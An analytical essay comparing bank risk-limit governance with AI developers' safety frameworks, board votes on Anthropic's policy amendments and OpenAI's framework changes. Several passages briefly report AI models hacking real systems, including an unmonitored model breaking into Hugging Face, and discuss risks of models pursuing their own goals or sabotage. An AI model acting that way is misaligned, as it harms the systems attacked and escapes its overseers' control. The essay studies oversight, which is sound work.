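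Suppose a bank has $20 billion of capital to absorb losses and would fall below the legal minimum if it lost more than $5 billion. The bonds it owns lose value when interest rates rise. The chief risk officer therefore proposes a limit of $3 billion on what the bank could lose from a sudden rise of two percentage points. In January, the board's risk committee asks why the figure isn't lower, reviews a stress test and approves the limit. It also sets an early warning at $2.4 billion.

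A common rule of thumb for estimating the loss is to multiply the bonds' value by the rise in rates and by the bonds' duration, which measures in years how sensitive their price is to rates. The bank owns $20 billion of bonds with a duration of five years, so the estimated loss is $20 billion × 2% × 5, or $2 billion.

In April, the treasury department, which invests the bank's spare cash, puts $8 billion into bonds that pay more but have a duration of eight years. The bonds add $8 billion × 2% × 8, or $1.28 billion, to the estimated loss, bringing it to $3.28 billion, which is over the limit.

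The risk staff notice on May 4. Under the bank's rules, the chief risk officer has two days to tell the chief executive, the risk committee and the OCC, and the treasury department must explain in writing how it will fix the problem. Treasury sells $6 billion of the new bonds, which brings the estimate down to $2.32 billion. The risk committee confirms this in its next quarterly report, and the head of treasury loses part of a bonus. The OCC's standards call for reporting, a written resolution and consequences, but leave the deadlines and penalties to the bank.

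The directors could instead have raised the limit to $3.5 billion. The standards allow that, but the directors would have had to vote, and an examiner could have asked them why.

The bank can also end the breach without selling bonds or asking for a vote, by changing what it assumes about deposits. So far, we have assumed that customers might withdraw their deposits tomorrow. If they leave the money in the bank at today's interest rates, the bank gains when rates rise, because it is borrowing cheaply. Suppose an analyst now assumes that $10 billion of deposits will stay for two and a half years. The estimated loss falls by $10 billion × 2% × 2.5, or $500 million, to $2.78 billion, which is back under the bank's limit.

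The analyst may be right, since customers often leave their money alone for years. But the directors who approved the limit in January relied on the old assumption, whether they knew it or not.

### The OCC's retreat

The heightened standards cover banks with at least $50 billion in assets, along with some smaller ones. On December 23, 2025, the OCC proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* (2026). The number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight. Some banks share a parent, so the number of covered banking organizations would fall from 31 to five.

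The OCC (2025) argues in its proposal that the standards are extremely prescriptive and give boards an "expansive administrative role," which includes approving the risk appetite statement. Under the proposal, directors of smaller banks would have more time to oversee strategy, major risks and senior management. The OCC estimated the paperwork at 3,776 hours per bank. It also asked whether to scrap the standards, and whether to drop the provision about directors challenging management.

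The proposal still appears to be pending. The comment period ended on March 2, 2026, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) listed no final version by December 2, so the $50 billion threshold seems to remain in force.

Supervision has become lighter anyway. In March, the OCC rescinded related guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis (OCC, 2026). In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that a month later the head of the OCC limited the number of days examiners can spend at a bank. A bank's board may still have to approve its risk limits, but examiners will have less time to ask what the directors understood.

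### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how a bank can satisfy a limit without reducing its risk. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in a 2013 report on what the press called the "London Whale" trades.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. One of the office's limits was on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A value at risk of $95 million at the 95% level means the office should lose more than $95 million on only about one trading day in 20.

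In January 2012, the office exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bankwide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the bank switched the office to a new model, and the office's measured risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million.

The traders then had plenty of room under the limit. Their credit portfolio roughly tripled in the first three months of the year, to $157 billion by face value, and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. JPMorgan later found that staff had run the new model through spreadsheets, copying some data by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The error understated market volatility. The bank went back to its old model in May.

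The new model's developer worked for the investment office, which benefited from the model. A separate group at the bank reviewed and approved the model despite problems with how it ran. The risks of such models were already known, as the OCC had issued guidance on managing them in 2011. OCC (2026) has since replaced that guidance.

There were other warnings besides value at risk. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. Reporting a breach is useful only if somebody then has to stop. At JPMorgan, managers often responded to a breach by questioning the limit.

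### Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption

Silicon Valley Bank made much the same change as the analyst in the invented example. The Federal Reserve, one of its supervisors, published a review of the bank's failure in April 2023.

The bank had used large deposits from technology companies to buy long-term bonds. It had a limit on how much a rise in interest rates could reduce its economic value, and had exceeded that limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022, as rates were rising, it began to assume that its deposits would stay for longer. This made its interest rate risk look smaller, although it kept the same bonds. The Federal Reserve judged the change poorly supported.

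In March 2023, the bank sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, including deposits the model had projected would stay for years. Regulators closed the bank the following morning.

The bank had also gone without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. According to the review, the directors did not get adequate information from management and did not hold executives accountable for the risks. But the Federal Reserve also blamed its own supervisors, who failed to appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and did not act quickly enough on the problems they found.

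People have drawn opposite lessons from this. Some think supervisors should have forced the bank to obey its limits. Jeremy Newell, a witness at a congressional hearing on the failure whom the OCC quotes in its proposal, complained that supervisors overwhelmingly examined banks' processes instead of their financial condition. Both views have some merit. Examiners who asked only whether the bank had a limit, a model and a committee would have found all three, while a simple estimate of the losses on its bonds would have shown the danger.

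Stockholder lawsuits would probably have added little, because holding too many long-term bonds is a business risk. A supervisor can order a bank to reduce that kind of risk before it causes a loss.

### Wells Fargo's growth cap

A supervisor can restrict a bank's growth when its board is weak, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo. For years, employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The company also agreed to replace four directors during 2018.

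The order required a plan to improve the board's oversight of management, as well as outside reviews of the changes. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it.

The Federal Reserve could act because the board's oversight was inadequate, whereas a Delaware stockholder would have had to prove that the directors acted in bad faith. The Federal Reserve's remedy was to restrict the bank's growth. A bank that cannot grow must turn away deposits and loans while its competitors take them, so the directors had a stronger reason to fix the problem than a fine of ordinary size would have given them.

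But the case also shows that board-approved limits can miss abuses of customers. Because of its size, Wells Fargo's main bank had to comply with the OCC's heightened standards from November 2014, yet the sales abuses continued until 2016. By the first count, customers paid only a few million dollars in fees on the unwanted accounts, a tiny amount compared with the earnings and capital that a bank's numerical limits protect. A limit on customer complaints might have caught the abuses, but only if the directors had thought to set one.

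### Do stronger risk managers make banks safer?

Three failures can't show whether independent risk staff usually help, because official reports rarely cover banks that avoid disaster. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli made a broader comparison in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Journal of Finance, 2013).

They studied more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and scored each one's risk management every year. The score combined six facts:

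- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had banking experience
- whether the committee met more often than average

The main measure of danger, tail risk, was the average fall in the company's stock price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or 12 to 13 days out of about 250.

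Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profitability the next, after accounting for other differences between the companies.

This is encouraging evidence for giving risk officers status and pay, but not proof. A cautious bank may be more likely to hire a powerful risk officer, and might have done well in the crisis without one. The authors used statistical methods meant to reduce this problem, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. The score also doesn't record whether directors voted on risk limits, so it supports the independent staff in the OCC's standards much better than it supports the annual vote.

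### A bank's system next to an AI framework

Much of a bank's system has a rough counterpart in the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| At a large bank | Closest part of an AI framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite statement | The developer's description of the risk it will accept | Mostly words |
| Numerical limit | Capability threshold | Measures what a model can do, not the expected harm |
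| Yearly board approval | Anthropic's board votes on changes; OpenAI's can reverse them | No law requires the vote |
| Independent head of risk | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership appoints the group |
| Quarterly report against limits | Anthropic's Risk Reports | Executives usually approve them |
| Breach report to board and supervisor | Staff reports of violations; incident reports to the state | Nothing like a bank's daily count of breaches |
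| Bank examiner | None | State officials mostly act afterwards |

AI developers can adopt three parts of the banks' approach fairly easily. Their directors can vote on thresholds, require a report whenever a model crosses a threshold or a team skips a test, and approve the appointment and pay of the official who runs the tests. None of this requires agreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

The OCC's rule about disagreements would be especially easy to copy. If a safety official thought a model was dangerous and the chief executive disagreed, the official would tell the directors. The directors could still side with the chief executive, but they couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them.

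The JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank cases point to a gap in current AI safety frameworks. Anthropic's directors vote on the text of its policy but not on the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. A developer could therefore keep a biological threshold unchanged but switch to a test that shows its model is below it.

A board could guard against this without approving every test. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the developer requires stronger safeguards at 65 or above. The team then proposes a new test, with the same cutoff, on which the model scores 50. The board could require the team to run both tests for three months, apply the stricter result in the meantime, and have someone outside the team explain the difference. The new test may well be more accurate, but the JPMorgan case is a reason to be suspicious when a developer reaches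 that conclusion just after its model exceeds the cutoff on the old one.

### A limit without an agreed unit

A bank can express most of its limits in dollars and check its estimates against actual results. If a model predicts that losses will exceed $95 million on one trading day in 20, that should happen on about 12 or 13 days a year. If it happens on 40 days, the model underestimates how often such losses occur.

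AI developers have no agreed unit for catastrophic risk and can't check their estimates this way. Suppose ten developers each promised to keep their yearly chance of causing a mass-casualty attack below one in 10,000. Even if each developer's true chance were ten times higher, at one in 1,000, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them caused an attack in ten years. Directors could therefore learn very little from a decade without an attack about whether the developers had kept their promise.

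Limits can still be useful. The FSB accepts that some risks cannot be quantified and asks banks to set limits for them that people can still assess. A capability threshold is a limit of that kind. Testers can observe whether a model guides a novice through making a known pathogen, even if nobody can say how many novices would try. However, the FSB also warns against ambiguous or subjective limits, and a threshold is both if it depends on whether a model's help is "significant".

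In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners on banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence." Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and that banks should not have to define a separate risk appetite for it. A bank can instead classify its uses of AI by their possible consequences, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it. This is sensible for a bank, where AI is one way of approving loans or catching fraud. The approach also suggests that an AI developer's board might limit how the company uses its own models, for example by capping the number of agents that may run without monitoring. That number would be much easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe.

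Banks and AI developers also differ in who bears the loss. Banks set limits relative to their own earnings, capital and ability to pay depositors. Bank failures hurt outsiders too, which is why governments supervise banks, but a limit that keeps a bank solvent also protects its depositors. If an AI developer set its limits in exactly the same way, they would leave out most of the damage from a catastrophe, because the developer could remain solvent after its model had helped to kill thousands of people.

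The FSB also advises banks not to base their limits strictly on what their peers do. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves, under certain conditions, to consider competitors' models when deciding what risk to accept. This raises a problem that banks also face when they loosen lending standards because their rivals have, since each loosening gives the others a reason to follow.

### Who would examine the board?

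Bank directors know that an examiner may read their minutes and ask what they understood when they approved a limit. The supervisor can also act before anyone loses money. AI developers' boards face nothing comparable. Under California's and the EU's AI rules, officials do not routinely question directors about their votes.

New York may come closest to bank-style supervision of AI companies, because its new AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. But the state's AI law grants much weaker powers than those of a bank supervisor, who can approve changes in directors or stop a company from growing.

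What a board does voluntarily matters more when there is no examiner. Anthropic's yearly outside review is a little like a bank's internal audit, but the reviewer can't cap the company's size after finding a violation.

### Should AI developers copy banks?

Several AI governance researchers think developers should borrow from this kind of system. Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* proposes a structure that the OCC's standards also use. The teams that build and sell models manage their own risks, separate risk staff check those teams, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Schuett argues this would expose risks that nobody is responsible for and help directors oversee management.

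In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, Leonie Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung address the lack of a unit for AI risk limits. A risk threshold caps the likelihood and severity of harm directly, much like a bank's limit. They recommend that companies define such thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. A board that followed this advice might vote on an acceptable chance of catastrophe, which takes more judgment than knowledge of biology, and ask its experts which capabilities would push the risk above that level.

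Siméon Campos and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI made a similar proposal in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. A developer would first state how much risk it tolerates. It would then pair each warning sign, such as a score on a hacking test, with a measurable standard for the developer's safeguards. This resembles how a bank turns its overall risk appetite into many smaller limits.

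The main argument against applying bank-style rules to AI developers is that they could produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. The OCC, which has supervised banks under these rules for more than a decade, now doubts that the rules are worth the burden for most of those banks. AI developers also change faster than banks. A yearly review suits a mortgage business, but Anthropic has revised its policy far more often than once a year. Numerical limits could make matters worse if directors trusted a guessed risk of one in 10,000 as much as a bank's figure for its bond losses.

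The OCC's doubts are weaker evidence against the analogy than they first appear, because it proposes to keep the standards for the largest and most complex banks, whose failure would do the most damage to everyone else. The leading AI developers resemble those banks more than the ones the OCC wants to exempt. The paperwork would take 3,776 hours a year, or about two full-time employees, which is a trivial cost for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

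The stronger objection is that banks' results depend on things an AI developer's board can't create by voting. JPMorgan had limits, risk staff, a model review group and a supervisor, and it still lost $6.2 billion. It could also reliably discover its mistake, because the losses appeared in its accounts within weeks and the bank survived them. An AI developer that adopted a flawed test might see nothing wrong until someone had used the model to cause a catastrophe.

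## Has board approval stopped any safety framework from being weakened?

No board is publicly known to have refused to let an AI developer weaken its safety framework. Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023, each time under a rule that requires board approval, and several of the amendments weakened it. The biggest amendment, in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to meet fixed safety standards regardless of what its competitors did.

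OpenAI's executives, who don't need a vote, have also loosened their framework. So far, the two companies' records differ less than their rules do.

### Eight amendments at Anthropic

The table sorts the main changes in six of the amendments, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other two, versions 3.1 and 3.3, mostly clarified or redrew thresholds, and it is hard to tell whether they made the policy stricter.

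| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping states develop weapons |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
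| 3.0 (February 2026) | No commitment to pause if safeguards fall short | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Nothing | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fewer employees must receive unredacted Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Anthropic had trouble following two of the rules it later loosened in version 2.0. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that it had not designed its tests in one area to show that its models were a required distance below the danger threshold. The new version doubled the testing interval and dropped the fixed distance. Anthropic had decent reasons for both changes, since the short interval left teams little time to improve their methods and nobody could measure the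 distance reliably. However, an organization that has trouble following a rule can usually find decent reasons to loosen it, as a bank can when it keeps exceeding a limit.

Version 2.2 also took effect at a convenient time, on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3, a package of safeguards against misuse and theft of its models. It widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 did not have to protect against, from only the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled engineer with access to the model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat it was worried about came from large numbers of users.

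The board that approved version 2.0 was not very independent of the people proposing it. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* lists its four members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps. The Amodeis are siblings and co-founders, and Dario, as chief executive, helps propose amendments. Razavi works for an investor in the company. If all four attended, the Amodeis needed only one more vote to approve it.

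### What version 3.0 gave up

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy set out the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. If a model was about to reach a capability threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, the company was supposed to pause. The next set of safeguards would probably have included security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a foreign government.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It keeps the company's existing safeguards but moves the tougher security standard to a list of industry-wide recommendations. It also drops the language that implied a pause.

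Anthropic's earlier promise always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The board had therefore already approved a much wider exception.

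Until 2026, Anthropic's policy started with strict requirements, which the company could relax if competitors were careless. The policy now starts with weaker requirements, which Anthropic must strengthen only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that its competitors are being careful. The starting point matters a great deal because such evidence will often be hard to get.

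One of the old requirements was also close to applying. If a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult." Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and removed the requirement. Anthropic had still done some of this work, since it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

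### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's official reason was that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives several other reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself and not the company.

The first is that the next set of requirements was out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model from governments by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much as a pause would.

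Karnofsky also thinks the old policy made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model was over the policy's threshold, it would have had to stop or slow down, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model was under it. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky argues that a company may be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this position. He argues that a developer that paused during this time would look alarmist and might make it easier for its rivals to raise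 money and hire people.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one success: it helped Anthropic make its models resist attempts to trick them into helping with weapons. That work takes cooperation from many teams, most of which have other priorities. The policy made it a goal for the whole company, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it otherwise. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

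These are serious arguments, but the one about pressure doesn't clearly support dropping the commitment. Any rule with painful consequences tempts people to misreport, and the usual remedy is independent measurement. But version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when a model is extremely capable and the public report is heavily redacted. Karnofsky thinks the capability threshold should ideally be lower. He attributes the current one partly to a lack of time and partly to a shortage of expert organizations without ties to Anthropic.

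### The critics and the replies

Many critics saw a broken promise. One LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression. But he helped design such policies in 2023 and never saw a voluntary pause as one of their main goals. He hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards and would give governments a basis for regulation. He was also surprised that critics gave so few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

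Another objection concerns how much a board vote is worth. One commenter argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever its leaders think pausing is a bad idea. Karnofsky replies that "we can revise anytime" is nothing like his experience. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. But he doesn't attribute any of that difficulty to the directors. He mostly describes people inside and outside the company who treated the old policy as sacred.

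Some critics also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders were likely to become extremely rich when the company went public, and that a commitment to pause could have made its stock less attractive. That is a good reason to want someone without the same financial interest to examine the leaders' arguments, though it doesn't show that the arguments were wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even a justified change will make people trust the company's next promise less. The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described the change as part of a trend in which developers weaken their commitments as profits grow. It added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked robust commitments against releasing models they considered highly dangerous.

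Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option because it is honest, and they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They worry most that other developers will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

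They also suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval to release any model above a certain capability level. The directors could have demanded that power in exchange for their votes, but they got a narrower one, the vote on Risk Reports that depend heavily on the risks posed by competitors.

### What the directors and trustees did

Very little is public about how Anthropic's board considered version 3.0. Anthropic has not published the vote, the trustees' advice, or any changes the directors or trustees requested. Karnofsky hardly mentions the board in his account, which is many thousands of words long.

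It is also unclear how many of the directors the Trust had appointed. According to Anthropic, the Trust's chair has named Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as two of its appointees. An anonymous blog post, Parallax's *The Trust*, dates the Trust's majority on the board to April 14, 2026, seven weeks after version 3.0 took effect. If that date is right, the Trust's appointees were not yet a majority when the board approved the rewrite. They could still have blocked it if they made up half the board and voted together, since an evenly split vote normally fails.

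Version 3.2, in late April, let the trustees demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. This may have been a response to unhappiness with version 3.0, either among the trustees or outside the company, but Anthropic did not give a reason in its changelog.

### OpenAI's changes without a vote

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 under a procedure that left the decision to management. It stopped tracking persuasion, meaning models' ability to change people's beliefs on a large scale, as a severe risk and moved it to its usage rules. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* linked this to growing pressure to release models faster.

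Anthropic's board had approved a similar exception for competitors' behavior six months earlier. Commercial pressure was probably strongest on this question, and the two companies adopted much the same policy, Anthropic by a board vote and the other by an executive decision.

In August 2026, OpenAI became more cautious. It slowed work on Astra, paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and announced a rewrite of its safety framework. It voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

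OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the board or the Safety and Security Committee, so it isn't clear who made these decisions. The committee may have insisted on the pause, approved it, or simply heard about it. The public explanations came from executives. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

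There is no known case of the committee blocking or rewriting a change to the framework itself. The committee's two known formal requests for a delay concerned particular models and came before the events of August.

Executives can also change how a framework works without changing its text. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement who all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior people in different teams now handle different risks. A rule like Anthropic's would not have required a board vote on this reorganization, because it covers only the policy's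 text.

Nolan (2026) reported in early September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had paused some training too. Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Two companies with very different approval rules both slowed down after their models had attacked real systems, so the attacks explain the slowdowns better than the rules do.

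### The board that fired Sam Altman

The best-known example of an AI developer's board using its power also shows how limited that power can be. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote.

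But the directors couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire them. Many employees were also about to sell stock at a very high price, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. By late on November 21, OpenAI had announced a deal for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

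The evidence is mixed on whether the OpenAI board's dispute with Sam Altman was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and, according to the company's summary, found a breakdown in trust, not a concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Fortune reported that former directors testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that Altman had misled them. If they are right, the board could not rely on what it was told long before it voted to remove him.

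A month after the crisis, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which relied on the board's power to reverse executives' decisions. The new directors had just seen most of the board members who fired the chief executive lose their seats.

Still, refusing an amendment is much less drastic than firing a popular chief executive. It seems unlikely that 700 people would resign because a biological threshold stayed the same. A refusal also leaves the company running as before, so the directors don't need anybody's cooperation to carry it out. The crisis suggests that directors will struggle to win a fight against both the staff and the main investor. Refusing an amendment could start such a fight if the company needed the amendment to release its next model.

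### How outside graders rate governance

Several organizations have graded AI developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors much stricter regulation of AI, has a panel of outside experts grade companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index*. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators. The "governance and accountability" area includes a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections.

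SaferAI scores the frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It looks at how a developer identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

| Assessment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Index*, July 2025: overall | C+ | C | C− |
| *AI Safety Index*, July 2025: governance and accountability | A− | C− | D |
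| *AI Safety Index*, December 2025: overall | C+ | C+ | C |
| SaferAI, 2025: overall | 35% | 33% | 20% |

Anthropic came first or tied for first in every row, and its lead was largest in governance. But seven months after it received an A−, its board approved version 3.0. The graders may still have been right, because they were assessing the company's arrangements, not predicting its decisions. A high governance grade means someone is in a position to refuse a bad change, but that person could choose to approve it.

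The general standard is also low, by SaferAI's scoring. In a later study, it scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have reached only 52%.

Williams and Freund's 2026 analysis is more useful on version 3.0, even though it has no grades, because it compares the old text with the new. Under a grading system, a company could drop a major commitment and still get a similar score if it added several new procedures at the same time.

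Experts supported a role for boards before most of these frameworks existed. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with all 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, including one that developers should have a board committee to oversee risk. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because it recorded what experts thought was a good idea before anyone could check whether it worked.

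### What two companies can show

A board that blocks an amendment in private leaves no public trace. Suppose executives at one company think of ten ways to weaken their framework over three years. They drop three because they expect the directors to object, and the directors reject two more in a closed meeting. At a second company, executives propose five amendments and the board approves them all. The public sees five amendments and no refusals at both companies, although the first board prevented half of the changes its executives considered and the second prevented none.

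The number of amendments is weak evidence of whether board approval has stopped any framework from being weakened. Anthropic has amended its policy eight times, while OpenAI has completed one major revision of its Preparedness Framework. If board approval made changes harder, one might expect Anthropic to have made fewer. But Anthropic's original policy was unusually specific, so it had more details to correct, and a company that must publish every small edit will appear to change its mind more often.

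The companies also differ in ways besides who approves amendments. Anthropic has the Trust and was founded by people who left OpenAI, partly over safety. A charity controls OpenAI, and two attorneys general monitor it. Any of these differences could affect how far a company weakens its framework. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. Comparing all 12 would be more informative, but the sample would still be small.

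Companies also choose their own approval rules, and executives who planned to weaken their framework whenever it became inconvenient would be unlikely to give the board a veto. If Anthropic's policy turns out to be more durable than its competitors', the reason may not be the board vote itself but that the people who agreed to it in 2023 were already less inclined to weaken the policy.
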